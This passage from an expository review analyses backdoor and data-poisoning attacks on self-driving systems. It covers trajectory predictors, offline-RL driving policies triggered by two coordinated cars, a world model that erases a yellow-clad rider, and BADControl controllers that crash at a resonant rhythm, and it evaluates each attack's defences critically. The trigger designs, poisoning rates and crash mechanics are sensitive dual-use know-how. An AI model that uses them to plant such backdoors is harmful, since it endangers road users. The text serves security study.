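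The difference may arise because masking lowers the effective poisoning rate. If the attacker's car is visible in only a quarter of the poisoned examples, a rate of 10% becomes 2.5%, while 30% becomes 7.5%, which is still above the 5% at which the composite trigger worked. Masking also leaves examples in which the third car behaves as the attacker wants without a visible trigger, which further weakens the link between the trigger and that behaviour. Keeping only the last position of each car, or hiding half of each path, also weakened the backdoor much more at 10% than at 30%. Masking reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly, so it may still be worth using against an attacker with limited access.

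In the last test, they tried to reduce the number of examples that a person has to look at. They used k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of groups, to group 9,041 examples by the shape of the future path. If a share f of a group is poisoned, the number n of random draws needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned example follows from

$$(1-f)^n\le 0.01$$

If half the examples in a group are poisoned, seven draws have a 0.8% chance (0.5⁷) of finding no poisoned example, so seven are enough. If nine in ten are poisoned, two draws are enough. The total for all groups was fewer than 200 draws, even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

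The calculation uses f, which the defender doesn't know, so they would have to choose the number of draws per group in advance and would miss groups where poisoned examples were sparser than expected. Grouping also saves no work, because at an overall poisoning rate of 5%, 90 random draws from the whole dataset are enough to satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.01.

Messaoud and colleagues seem to have reached the same view. In the 2023 abstract they called clustering a promising aid to manual inspection, but in the 2024 abstract they reported that none of the three defences beats inspecting random samples. The 2024 revision looks unfinished, because its conclusion still recommends clustering and its text contains placeholders for missing references. The EPFL repository lists the 2023 version as not peer reviewed.

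Random inspection takes 459 draws to have a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned example in the sample when the poisoning rate is 1%, and about 4,600 when it is 0.1%. Even then, the inspector may not recognise the example, since a single scene in which one car brakes and another car ahead also slows down may not look wrong.

A later study with a similar title, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, extended the attack to a second model, Wayformer, and a second dataset, Argoverse 2, again poisoning 5% of the training examples. The weakness is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Autobot. The study's defence runs during driving and filters out any nearby vehicle to which the model assigns abnormally high attention. The study reports that this lowers attack success without reducing accuracy on clean data. But a car braking hard directly ahead also deserves unusual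 attention, so a developer would want to test the filter on real emergencies before relying on it.

### Poisoning without false future paths

Messaoud and colleagues falsified the record of what the third car did next, which an inspector could detect. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes an earlier attack, IMPOSITION, that avoids this by changing the past movements of one or more nearby cars while the model trains on the true future paths. This is similar to clean-label attacks on image classifiers.

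To make true paths teach a false forecast, the attacker uses a substitute model and looks for changes that minimise

$$\mathcal{A}=1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

Here g_train is the gradient from the poisoned example, which sets the direction in which ordinary training will adjust the weights, and g_adv is the gradient that training directly on the attacker's chosen forecast would produce. 𝒜 is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give an 𝒜 of 0.04, so an ordinary training step would move the weights in almost the direction the attacker wants.

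The altered cars must also drive plausibly. IMPOSITION shifts a car's path by at most one metre sideways or lengthwise, which is the space on each side of a 1.7-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane. A simple model of steering and acceleration then keeps the path drivable.

The tests used nuScenes, a poisoning rate of 5% and two prediction models, AgentFormer and Trajectron++. A triggered forecast counted as a success if its error grew by more than one metre, and a clean forecast counted as correct if its error grew by less than half a metre. By end-point error, the results were:

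| Victim model | Attacker's substitute model | Clean forecasts still correct | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | AgentFormer | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Trajectron++ | Trajectron++ | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | 91.4% | 81.9% |

According to the paper, it makes a negligible difference whether the substitute model has the same design as the victim. That is true for Trajectron++, but against AgentFormer, using a substitute with a different design lowered the attack's success rate by more than 11 points. A less demanding version of the attack, which used hand-made scenarios, succeeded in 64% to 67% of cases and left only 73% to 77% of clean forecasts correct.

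The success criterion is also lenient. AgentFormer's end-point error was already 4.1 metres on clean data, and an extra metre in any direction counted as a successful attack, even if the forecast did not follow the path the attacker had chosen. Messaoud and colleagues used a harder test in that respect, because they measured the distance to a specific path.

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2024) presented a revised attack under the same title at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. It alters the path of one attacking car, then reshapes the road layout in the poisoned scene so that the altered path looks normal. The attacker still needs no knowledge of the victim's model, but must now be able to change the map data. Without knowledge of the victim's model, the attack succeeded in 91.1% of cases on the prediction model HiVT and 78.6% on MMTransformer. When the attacker's substitute model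 had the same design as the victim's, the figures were 96.2% and 85.9%.

The CVPR supplement tested this disguise against trajectory smoothing, which irons out small irregularities in the recorded paths before training:

| Model | Error on clean data | Error with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no smoothing | 0.66 m | – | – |
| No attack, smoothing | 0.78 m | – | – |
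| Attack, no smoothing | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91.1% |
| Disguised attack, smoothing | 2.18 m | 2.94 m | 88.4% |
| Undisguised attack, smoothing | 2.41 m | 2.61 m | 64.1% |

Smoothing seems more useful than Pourkeshavarz and colleagues conclude. They call it ineffective because the disguised attack lost fewer than three points. But with smoothing, the poisoned model's error on clean data was nearly three times the unpoisoned model's, so a developer would know that something was wrong. They attribute most of the loss on clean data to smoothing itself by subtracting an 18% rise in error from a 21-point fall in the share of correct forecasts, but those quantities aren't comparable.

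Adding random noise to the test paths, to imitate imperfect driving and sensing, lowered the attack success rate by about five or eight points. The size of the drop is uncertain because some tables in the supplement give 95.3% as the clean score and 91.1% as the success rate, while others swap the two.

### How long a false forecast lasts

All these experiments compared forecasts with recorded paths. None connected the prediction model to a planner or measured crashes, so their results don't show how often the ego vehicle would make a dangerous move.

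The danger would depend heavily on how long the false forecast lasted. In the tests by Messaoud and colleagues, the braking trigger fills the model's whole two-second input window. Half a second later, the first part of the movement has dropped out of the window and the attacker's car is standing still. If the backdoor requires the complete pattern, the forecast will soon return to normal. In the earlier example of a turn across traffic, an ego vehicle that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared moves only 25 centimetres in half a second and could stop again safely. If the false forecast lasted two seconds, the ego vehicle would be four metres into the turn.

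*Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how adversarial attacks similarly weaken as normal movement fills the model's input. It cites one attack that instead places objects beside a parked car to confuse the victim's lidar. This causes errors in the parked car's apparent movement, which carry into the forecast and can make the victim's car react unsafely.

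An attacker could try to prolong the effect by also poisoning examples in which the trigger is only partly visible. But a partial trigger, such as a car that has just finished braking, is much more common in ordinary traffic than the full pattern, so other drivers would activate the backdoor more often.

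## 2025: coordinated cars as the trigger

In 2023, Messaoud and colleagues found that two cars moving in coordination worked well as a trigger, but they did not pursue the idea because an attacker would have to drive both. Chen and colleagues based an attack on such pairs and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. In their main example, one car passes the ego vehicle on the left while another passes on the right, and the ego vehicle then swerves left. The backdoor is in the driving policy itself, so the attack doesn't depend on a planner acting on a false forecast.

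For their single-car trigger, Yu and Liu assumed that the attacker controlled the whole training run. Here the attacker can only add altered drives to a dataset and later put two cars on the road. The attacker needs many examples with both cars in the right place at the right time, and the policy has to learn that one passing car is not enough to trigger the manoeuvre.

### A formula for a manoeuvre

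Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Engineers use it in simulation to check whether a self-driving car breaks a safety rule. Chen and colleagues apply it to the attacker's cars instead. They define three conditions, each of which refers to a region of the road and a time window from t_s to t_e:

- *Reach*: the car is inside the region at some moment in the window.
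- *Avoid*: the car is never inside the region during the window.
- *Stay*: the car is inside the region for the whole window.

A yes-or-no answer would not tell the attacker whether a failed attempt missed by one metre or by fifty, so the logic also gives each path a score. Let h(t) be the car's distance from the nearest edge of the region at time t, positive inside the region and negative outside. The standard scores are

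$$\rho_{\text{reach}}=\max_{t_s\le t\le t_e}h(t),\qquad \rho_{\text{stay}}=\min_{t_s\le t\le t_e}h(t),\qquad \rho_{\text{avoid}}=\min_{t_s\le t\le t_e}\big(-h(t)\big)$$

A positive score means the path meets the condition. When two cars must both meet their conditions, the combined score is the lower of their two scores.

Suppose each car must reach the stretch between 10 and 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, in its own lane, between the third and fifth seconds. At three, four and five seconds, the left-hand car is 6, 11 and 16 metres ahead, so h is −4, 1 and 4, and its reach score is 4. The right-hand car is 1, 5 and 8 metres ahead and scores −2. The pair therefore scores −2 and fails. If the right-hand car starts three metres farther ahead, its score rises to 1 and the pair succeeds.

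The attacker's cars follow simple driving programs that keep them in lane at a safe distance and let them overtake or brake. If the score is not positive, the attacker randomly changes the starting positions and speeds and reruns the simulation. This way, the attacker does not have to calculate exact paths, and the cars always obey the simulator's physics.

The triggers in the experiments use only the reach condition. Their formulas specify where each car must be and when, but not how it gets there. The driving programs produce the passing and braking.

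### Writing the trigger into recorded drives

Chen and colleagues drive the attacker's cars around the ego vehicle in a simulator, record the resulting states and then change the action and reward stored with each one:

$$(s_t,\;a_t,\;r_t)\;\longrightarrow\;(s_t,\;a^{\dagger},\;r^{\dagger})$$

The target action a† is a sudden left turn or sudden braking. The new reward r† is half the maximum final reward, a moderate value meant to let the policy link the trigger to the action without overfitting to the poisoned drives. The attacker doesn't need to edit the states, whereas Gong and colleagues had to paint a white patch into each image.

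However, the altered rewards may not match the recorded motion. The simulator, MetaDrive, calculates the reward from the distance the car gains along the road, with a penalty of 5 for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road. A developer who knows this formula could recompute the rewards from the recorded motion and find the false ones. The poisoned drives are also much shorter than normal ones. Chen and colleagues plotted each drive's total reward against its total cost, a measure of unsafe driving, and judged the effect of the poisoning negligible, although they noticed a slight difference where both values were low. Listing the shortest drives might have made the difference more obvious.

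The dishonest annotation supplier needs unusual access to make these changes and must also add a lot of data. The poisoning rate is 10%, as in the work by Gong and colleagues, and the attacker adds an equal number of harmless decoy drives, so roughly a fifth of the dataset comes from the attacker.

### Teaching the policy to ignore a single car

The early policies that swerved when only one car passed had learned something consistent with their training data. Let p₁ be 1 if a car has just passed on the left and p₂ be 1 if one has just passed on the right. In every poisoned example, both are 1 and the steering command is the target a*. A linear rule

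$$\hat y=v_1p_1+v_2p_2$$

fits these examples whenever v₁ + v₂ = a*. If both weights start at zero, training adjusts them equally and ends with v₁ = v₂ = a*/2. A single passing car then produces half the swerve. Ordinary drives could correct this if they contained enough single passes, but evidently they did not.

Chen and colleagues solved the problem with negative training, which adds near-miss drives in which the ego vehicle carries on driving correctly. They call these drives "patch trajectories", although they have nothing to do with patch triggers. In the small model, a near miss is an example with only one passing car and a steering command of zero. No linear rule can fit these examples as well as the poisoned ones, but a single nonlinear unit can:

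$$\hat y=a^{*}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1+p_2-1)$$

It outputs zero for one car and the full target action for two.

One trigger is two cars passing together. Without negative training, manoeuvres that almost matched this trigger made the ego vehicle fail in 100% of drives on all three test maps. With negative training, the failure rate was 0–11%. For a second trigger, in which one car passes and the other overtakes, negative training cut the failure rate for near matches from 78–89% to 0–13%. The real triggers still worked about as well as before. There are no such figures for the most complex trigger.

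These results don't establish that only the exact trigger works. The test seems to have reused the starting positions and speeds that produced the near-miss training drives, so it provides little evidence about new ones. A drive also counted as a near miss only if its score was below −15. If the score is in metres, a car could miss its target area by three car lengths and not qualify, so the test would have left out the paths most similar to the trigger.

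Moving the threshold closer to zero brought in more similar paths but made the attack less reliable. On what appears to be the easy map, failure rates under the three triggers fell from 100%, 100% and 90% to 91%, 90% and 79%. Very similar paths with opposite correct actions are hard for a policy to tell apart.

On one of the harder maps, the policy also failed less often in near-miss drives (about one in ten) than in ordinary drives without the trigger (one in three). Each rate comes from 100 drives, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The near-miss drives were probably easier in some other way, which makes their low failure rate harder to interpret.

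### Three maps, three triggers

MetaDrive provided easy, medium and hard maps, and the medium and hard maps had features such as crossroads and roundabouts. The ego vehicle had to reach its destination without crashing. In the simplest trigger, two cars pass the ego vehicle together and stay in their own lanes. In the next, one car passes on one side while the other overtakes. In the most complex, one car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while the other overtakes.

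The main tests used COptiDICE, an offline learning method that had performed best on these driving tasks in earlier work. Each figure is an average over 100 drives, and the target action is a sudden left turn:

| Map | Trigger | Reward, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Failures, no trigger | Failures, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Two cars pass together | 368 | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | One passes, one overtakes | 360 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
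| Easy | One brakes, one overtakes | 385 | 131 | 0% | 90% |
| Medium | Two cars pass together | 310 | 43 | 15% | 100% |
| Medium | One passes, one overtakes | 300 | 38 | 21% | 89% |
| Medium | One brakes, one overtakes | 303 | 69 | 34% | 73% |
| Hard | Two cars pass together | 268 | 82 | 33% | 100% |
| Hard | One passes, one overtakes | 255 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| Hard | One brakes, one overtakes | 246 | 76 | 21% | 56% |

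Policies without a backdoor scored 388, 319 and 267 on the three maps and failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of drives. On the easy map, the poisoned policies lost at most 7% of the clean reward, and a developer who checked only whether the car arrived would have noticed nothing.

Some failures under the trigger would have happened anyway. On the hard map, the most complex trigger raised the failure rate from 21% to 56%, so the attack accounts for about 35 percentage points. With 100 drives, the true rate under the trigger could plausibly be between 46% and 66%. Chen and colleagues report no error bars and don't say whether a policy trained a second time on the same data would behave the same way.

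A reward of 8 on the easy map means that the ego vehicle travelled only a short distance, about 18 metres if it left the road and lost 10 points. In the same test, its average displacement error was 107 metres, measured against the path of a policy without a backdoor. Most of that error arose because the car without the backdoor kept driving after the poisoned one had crashed, not because the poisoned car swerved that far.

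Like the work by Yu and Liu, the paper lacks an important comparison. It scores the unpoisoned policies only on drives without the attacker's cars, though it does illustrate one unpoisoned car staying on course while two others pass. Some failures under the most complex trigger may therefore come from the sudden braking itself. This is less of a concern when the trigger is two cars simply driving past.

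Sudden braking also worked as a target action. Two cars passing together made the ego vehicle fail in every drive, and the other two triggers caused failures in 53% to 85% of drives. A failure means only that the car didn't reach its destination safely, so stopping on an empty road would count the same as being hit from behind.

Higher poisoning rates made the backdoor easier to notice because they lowered the reward even without a trigger. On the hard map, this reward fell from 268 at 10% poisoning to 256 at 20%, 180 at 30% and 67 at 40%. The lowest rate Chen and colleagues tested was 10%, ten times the rate in *Stop-and-Go*. At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded less often when the trigger used more cars.

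### Learning methods and their weak points

Chen and colleagues also poisoned the training data of four other methods. The first, behaviour cloning, is plain imitation learning, and the second is a "safe" version that copies only drives with a low cost. BCQ considers actions similar to those in the data and picks the one with the highest expected reward. CDT uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to choose an action based on the recent sequence of events. The table shows how often each poisoned policy failed with and without the trigger. For behaviour cloning, BCQ and CDT, the trigger was two cars passing together and the target action was the left turn.

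| Method | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| Behaviour cloning, safe drives only | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

BCQ and COptiDICE both keep the policy close to the recorded data, because a policy trained offline can't test unfamiliar actions. This offers no protection when the attacker has written the data. In states where two cars are passing, the target action may be almost the only one recorded.

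Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, including the false ones, so only the altered actions can affect it. The attack on it essentially did not work on the hard map, where the ego vehicle failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as successful on all three of their main methods. On the easy map, poisoning also cut behaviour cloning's reward from 211 to 95 when the trigger was absent, a drop that any developer would notice.

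Training only on safe drives didn't help, because the poisoned drives are short and have low safety penalties, so they pass the filter. The filter may even help the attacker. If it discarded 40% of the genuine drives and none of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to about 16%.

CDT was harder to attack than COptiDICE. Chen and colleagues suspect that CDT's randomness lets the car try other actions when the trigger appears. *TrojanTO* describes a similar pattern, in which backdoors that rely on altered rewards largely fail on models of this kind, but attributes it to the models being large and learning from whole sequences. Chen's attack alters actions as well as rewards, which may be why it still added between 31 and 58 percentage points to CDT's failure rate.

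The argument that poisoning affects offline and online reinforcement learning equally is less convincing. A policy that learns online tries the swerve itself, crashes and receives the penalty. The false association would survive only if the attacker could also change the rewards in the simulator, as Kiourti and colleagues did in Atari games.

### Smoothing and noisy gradients

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that a developer can apply during training against the trigger with two cars passing together. The first was smoothing, which replaces each recorded action with a weighted average of that action and its neighbours and should weaken any sudden command. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues had smoothed the paths of other cars, whereas Chen and colleagues smoothed the ego vehicle's own steering and throttle.

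Smoothing cut failures under the braking attack from 100% to between 21% and 31%. On the two harder maps, a poisoned policy may fail about that often without any trigger, so smoothing may have removed most of the backdoor's effect on whether the car arrived. On the easy map, where ordinary failures are close to zero, the remaining 21% probably comes from the attack.

Even with smoothing, the left turn caused failure in every drive. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the more complex coordination of speed and steering that a turn requires. A simpler explanation is that a weak brake command only slows the car for a moment, while a weak steering command can take it off the road if it lasts. Slight turns also took the car off the road in the 2018 billboard attack.

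The paper gives no figures for how smoothing affects normal driving. Smoothing would also soften genuine emergency braking in the training data, and a developer would want the policy to learn that braking accurately.

The other defence, DP-SGD, changes how each batch of n training examples adjusts the weights. In its usual form, it replaces the average gradient with

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\text{noise}\right)$$

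where g_i is the gradient from example i. Any gradient longer than C shrinks to that length, so no single example can change the weights very much. The added noise hides small individual influences.

DP-SGD left the failure rate at 100% for both target actions on every map. It limits how much each training example can change the weights, which works better against a few extreme examples than against a large, consistent set. The poisoned drives did not produce unusually large gradients, so DP-SGD had little to shrink. They also made up a tenth of the data and all pushed the weights in a similar direction, so limiting each one did little to reduce their combined effect.

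### What the policy can see

Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as one that turns raw sensor data into steering and throttle, but their own policy takes in a list of 259 numbers from the simulator. These describe the ego vehicle's motion, the route ahead and the distances to surrounding vehicles within 50 metres, so the policy does not have to detect cars in a camera image or a real lidar scan. The simulated fog only set 5% of the distance readings to zero. In fog on the medium map, the trigger still caused failure in 89% of drives, compared with 39% without the trigger.

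The list describes a single moment, and the paper mentions no memory in the policies that produced the main results. A policy without memory can detect that two cars are, for example, side by side a short distance ahead, but not that they came from behind. The backdoor may therefore respond only to the end points of the two trajectories that make up the trigger.

This would explain a failed experiment on speed. Chen and colleagues wanted the backdoor to react only when the two cars passed at 60 miles per hour, but it reacted at anything from 25 to 80. Adding near-miss drives at other speeds did not help. The distances measured at one moment look the same whether the other cars are fast or slow, so a policy without memory cannot tell these drives apart.

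On the road, this tolerance would help the attacker, because two drivers could not match an exact speed. It would also make false activations more likely. In dense traffic, an ego vehicle often has a car ahead of it in each neighbouring lane, even if neither has just passed. The near-miss tests don't show how the policy would respond to this arrangement. Chen and colleagues have not tried the attack with real vehicles, though they argue that real cars could follow the paths because the simulated ones obeyed physical limits.

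### How often traffic produces the triggers

Chen and colleagues searched a sample of 50,000 records from NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle movements on two freeways and two city streets in 2005 and 2006, to show that their triggers are rare. They report frequencies of 0.130% for two cars passing together, 0.100% for the trigger with one car passing and one overtaking, and 0.065% for the trigger with braking.

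The first figure is a share of passing events, not of driving time or distance. About one in 770 events in which cars passed another vehicle met the strict timing condition. Chen and colleagues could not find a natural denominator for the other two triggers, so they used the number of passing events for those too, as an approximation.

The search conditions for those two triggers also differ from the triggers themselves. The condition for the overtaking trigger was one car moving from a neighbouring lane to directly in front of the ego vehicle, whether or not a second car passed. The condition for the braking trigger was a car staying about 50 feet (15 metres) ahead for three seconds, which involves neither braking nor overtaking. The count is therefore useful only for the trigger with two cars passing together, and even there it probably understates how often the backdoor would activate,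 because the policy reacts to a wider range of movements than the search counted. Without a rate per kilometre, developers also can't use the count to work out how much test driving would be enough.

### Results that do not match

Errors in several tables limit what the smaller experiments can show. In the comparison of the two target actions, the clean rewards for the medium and hard maps are swapped, appearing as 267 and 319 instead of 319 and 267. The left-turn results for two of the triggers are swapped in the same way, but those for the most complex trigger are not, so it is unclear which braking results belong to which map.

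A test of single-car triggers has a more serious problem. On the medium and hard maps, every figure for one passing car matches the figure for two cars passing together to the last decimal place, even though the target action was braking in one test and a left turn in the other. This looks like a copying error. On the easy map, where the figures differ, one passing car made the ego vehicle fail in every drive. But a backdoor that any passing car can activate would soon be noticed.

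Another test varied the size of the attacker's cars, supposedly on the easy map alone. But the clean rewards listed for the small, medium and large cars are identical to those for the easy, medium and hard maps, respectively. The test may have changed the map along with the car size, in which case it cannot isolate the effect of size.

None of these errors undermines the main result on the easy map, because the difference between rewards of 368 and 8 is far too large to come from a mislabelled row.

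### The claim to be first

Chen and colleagues make too broad a claim when they describe their work as the first to establish that trajectory-based backdoor attacks are feasible. Three years earlier, Yu and Liu had used another car's manoeuvres to make a driving policy crash. They had also claimed to be the first to combine space and time in a trigger for reinforcement learning. In a 2024 journal article, Yu and colleagues reported success rates above 98% for a similar attack and a change of less than 1% in clean performance. The 2025 paper cites neither work. It cites *Stop-and-Go* but groups it with attacks that add a small patch to the policy's input, although the *Stop-and-Go* trigger is a combination of two speeds and a gap.

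The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to end-to-end driving, because Chen's policy outputs steering and throttle directly, while the policy in the 2022 attack only chose manoeuvres. The 2025 attack also needs no control over the training run, and it uses two cars whose individual movements look ordinary.

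## 2025 to 2026: poisoned world models, controllers and adaptable networks

Chen and colleagues put their backdoor in the policy that steers the car. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers put backdoors in less obvious places. *BadDreamer* corrupts a world model, *BADControl* corrupts a low-level controller, and VillainNet hides a backdoor in one of the many configurations of a network that changes its structure while in use.

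### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

Shuai and colleagues attacked VaViM, a world model that turns video frames into tokens and predicts the next tokens. A second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to output a path for the ego vehicle. In the experiment, VaViM received four front-camera frames and predicted the next four.

The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow. The researchers edited the rider into the first four frames, changing the size and position from frame to frame so that the rider seemed to approach. They left the next four frames unedited, with no rider in them, so the model learned that a rider in yellow disappears. They matched the rider's lighting to sunny, rainy and night-time scenes so that the model would not tie the trigger to just one of these conditions.

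Someone who checked only the frames that VaViM learned to predict would find nothing wrong, because they are all real. Playing the whole sequence would reveal the attack, since the rider vanishes from one frame to the next, but the rider may appear in only a few frames, such as four of the 39 in one scene.

The researchers fine-tuned VaViM on 28,130 short sequences from nuScenes and reported a poisoning rate of 5%. The true rate may have been slightly higher, because the 1,707 poisoned sequences they report per training pass are 6.1% of the training sequences, and 5% only if the validation sequences are included. They then froze VaViM and trained VaVAM on top of it, using correct recorded paths. From these paths, VaVAM learned to keep going when the forecast shows a clear road.

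The table shows how often the rider vanished from all four predicted frames, how often VaVAM chose an unsafe path, and how often both happened in the same test:

| Poisoning rate | Frames with the rider | Rider erased | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All four | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | All four | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | All four | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 0% | Some may lack the rider | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
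| 2.5% | Some may lack the rider | 77.6% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| 5% | Some may lack the rider | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

Even the unpoisoned model lost the rider and drove on in one test out of eight, so the attack at 5% accounts for about 74 of the 86.2 percentage points. The paper does not give the number of tests. Its appendix lists 28 sequences for validating the attack, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. Of the nine percentages in the top half of the table, all but the 90.3% match whole numbers out of 80. If there were about 80 tests, the true rate behind the 86.2% could plausibly be anywhere between 77% and 92%.

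Shuai and colleagues describe a chain in which VaViM erases the rider and VaVAM therefore drives on. Their results at 2.5% poisoning only partly fit this explanation. The rider stayed visible in 13.8% of those tests, and the figures imply that VaVAM chose an unsafe path every time this happened, but in only 81% of the tests where the rider vanished. At 5% poisoning, VaVAM still drove on in about half of the few tests where the rider stayed visible. This may be because VaVAM uses the internal representation rather than the finished video. The representation may lose the information that a rider is dangerous even when the video still shows one. A developer who checked the predicted videos for missing riders could then overlook some of the failures.

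### What counted as an unsafe path

No car drove in this experiment. In cases where the car should have yielded, Shuai and colleagues counted its path as unsafe if it ended at a forward position of at least 1.0, but they do not state the unit.

If the unit is metres, the rule is too strict to separate dangerous paths from safe ones. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, still moves 10 metres before it stops, so its path would count as unsafe. So would the path of a car that steers around the rider, as the unpoisoned system does in the paper's example. Yet the unpoisoned system had an unsafe path in only 17.5% of tests. Either the car was almost stationary in most of them, the unit is not metres, or the scoring used information missing from the definition. The large gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned systems still shows that the backdoor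 changed VaVAM's paths, but it is much weaker evidence that a car would have hit the rider.

The clean scores are also puzzling, because the poisoned model did better than the unpoisoned one. Its FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 22.8 against 29.5. Its minADE, the error of the best of ten proposed paths, was 33.8 against 37.2, again without a unit. If the unit is metres, errors that large would make either system useless for driving. Pasting riders into the training data is unlikely to improve a model, so the two versions may have differed in some other way, or the scores may vary a lot between training runs. The comparison therefore can't show how much the backdoor reduces clean performance.

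The backdoor also reacted to other riders. It both erased the rider and produced an unsafe path in 24.6% of tests with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is not a general response to riders or yellow objects. These do not trigger it at full strength, but a developer would investigate if test cars ignored one blue rider in four. The negative training that Chen and colleagues used against near misses might lower these rates, since it would add examples in which a blue rider stays in view.

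The blue riders help rule out the possibility that VaViM learned to react to traces of image editing instead of the rider. All the riders in the experiment came from the same editing process, but the blue ones had a much weaker effect. Still, nobody has tested the backdoor with a real person on a real bicycle, or on a car whose lidar could detect the rider independently.

### A controller that overreacts to one rhythm

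*BADControl*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes backdoors in two common designs of the low-level controller that carries out the planner's path. Such a controller may have only three adjustable numbers, compared with millions of weights in a neural network. A PID controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An LQR controller multiplies several measurements, such as distance and relative speed, by fixed numbers chosen to minimise a weighted total of error and control effort.

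Engineers often tune these numbers on recorded drives, which an attacker can poison. But three numbers can't encode a visual trigger such as a yellow square. *BADControl* instead exploits the controller's frequency response, meaning how strongly the car reacts to a disturbance that repeats at a given rate. Similarly, small pushes on a child's swing build up a large movement at the right rhythm but do very little at another.

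Take a simple cruise controller that sets the car's acceleration to k_p e + k_d ė, where e is how much the gap to the car ahead exceeds the desired gap, and ė is how fast that excess is growing. If the car ahead speeds up and slows down smoothly, with peak acceleration a and frequency ω, the gap eventually swings either side of its normal length by

$$E=\frac{a}{\sqrt{(k_p-\omega^2)^2+k_d^2\,\omega^2}}$$

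With k_p at 0.3 and a at 1 metre per second squared, two versions of this invented controller behave as follows:

| Time for one cycle | Swing with k_d = 1.0 | Swing with k_d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 seconds | 3.3 m | 3.4 m |
| 11.4 seconds | 1.8 m | 12.1 m |
| 3.1 seconds | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |

The two controllers behave almost identically in slow and fast traffic. But when the car ahead speeds up and slows down once every 11.4 seconds, the second controller lets the gap swing nearly seven times as far as the first does. A normal gap of 15 metres shrinks to about 3 when the car ahead varies its speed by only about 6.5 kilometres per hour either way, and a slightly stronger manoeuvre would cause a crash. The car ahead has to repeat the cycle, because the swing reaches 58% of its full size after one cycle and 82% after two.

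### Raising the peak with poisoned data

The attack in *BADControl* changes recorded data D by a small amount Δ so that the tuning process itself picks a controller with a high peak:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \max_{\omega}\ \big|G_{\kappa(D+\Delta)}(\omega)\big|$$

Here κ(D + Δ) is the controller tuned on the altered data, and G(ω) is the factor by which the controlled car amplifies a disturbance at frequency ω. (With several inputs and outputs, the largest singular value of G replaces its absolute value.) The attacker limits the size of each change and the share of the data that changes. The car must also stay stable, or an engineer would reject the controller immediately. The attacker needs a model of how the car moves and must know the victim's tuning method.

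The changes can be tiny. In a test on an LQR lane-keeping controller, altering 10% of the data points, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset, raised the peak amplification from 1 to 2.5. With changes less than half as large, the peak was 1.13 at the same 10%, and the attack had to alter half the data to reach 3.0. The attacker's changes all push the controller the same way, whereas random sensor noise of this size would mostly cancel out.

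### Crashes in the simulator and the laboratory

For cruise control, BADControl simulated three cars in CARLA. The attacker drove in front, an ordinary car with a clean controller followed, and the victim came last. The middle car copied the attacker's speed changes and passed them on to the victim, which hit the middle car while the attacker drove away undamaged.

In one example, the cars travelled at 72 kilometres per hour, 15 metres apart, and the attacker's acceleration peaked at 2.5 metres per second squared. The attacker first slowed, then sped up after 5.5 seconds, but the victim kept braking for another 1.5 seconds. When the attacker slowed again at 11 seconds, the victim was still accelerating and reached 100 kilometres per hour. It began to brake a second later but still hit the car ahead while travelling about 19 kilometres per hour faster than it.

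| Attacker's peak acceleration | Crashes, backdoored PID | Crashes, backdoored LQR | Crashes, clean controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3.0 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 5.0 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 100% crash rate in the paper's abstract comes from the second row. If the tests covered every combination of speed, gap and acceleration in steps of 0.5, the overall crash rates were 60% for PID and 87% for LQR. The stronger manoeuvres are also easy to notice. At the trigger frequency in the example, a peak acceleration of 5 metres per second squared makes the attacker's speed rise and fall by about 65 kilometres per hour every 11 seconds. Even the gentler manoeuvre in the example changes the speed by about 33 kilometres per hour. On a motorway, other drivers would probably change lanes to get away.

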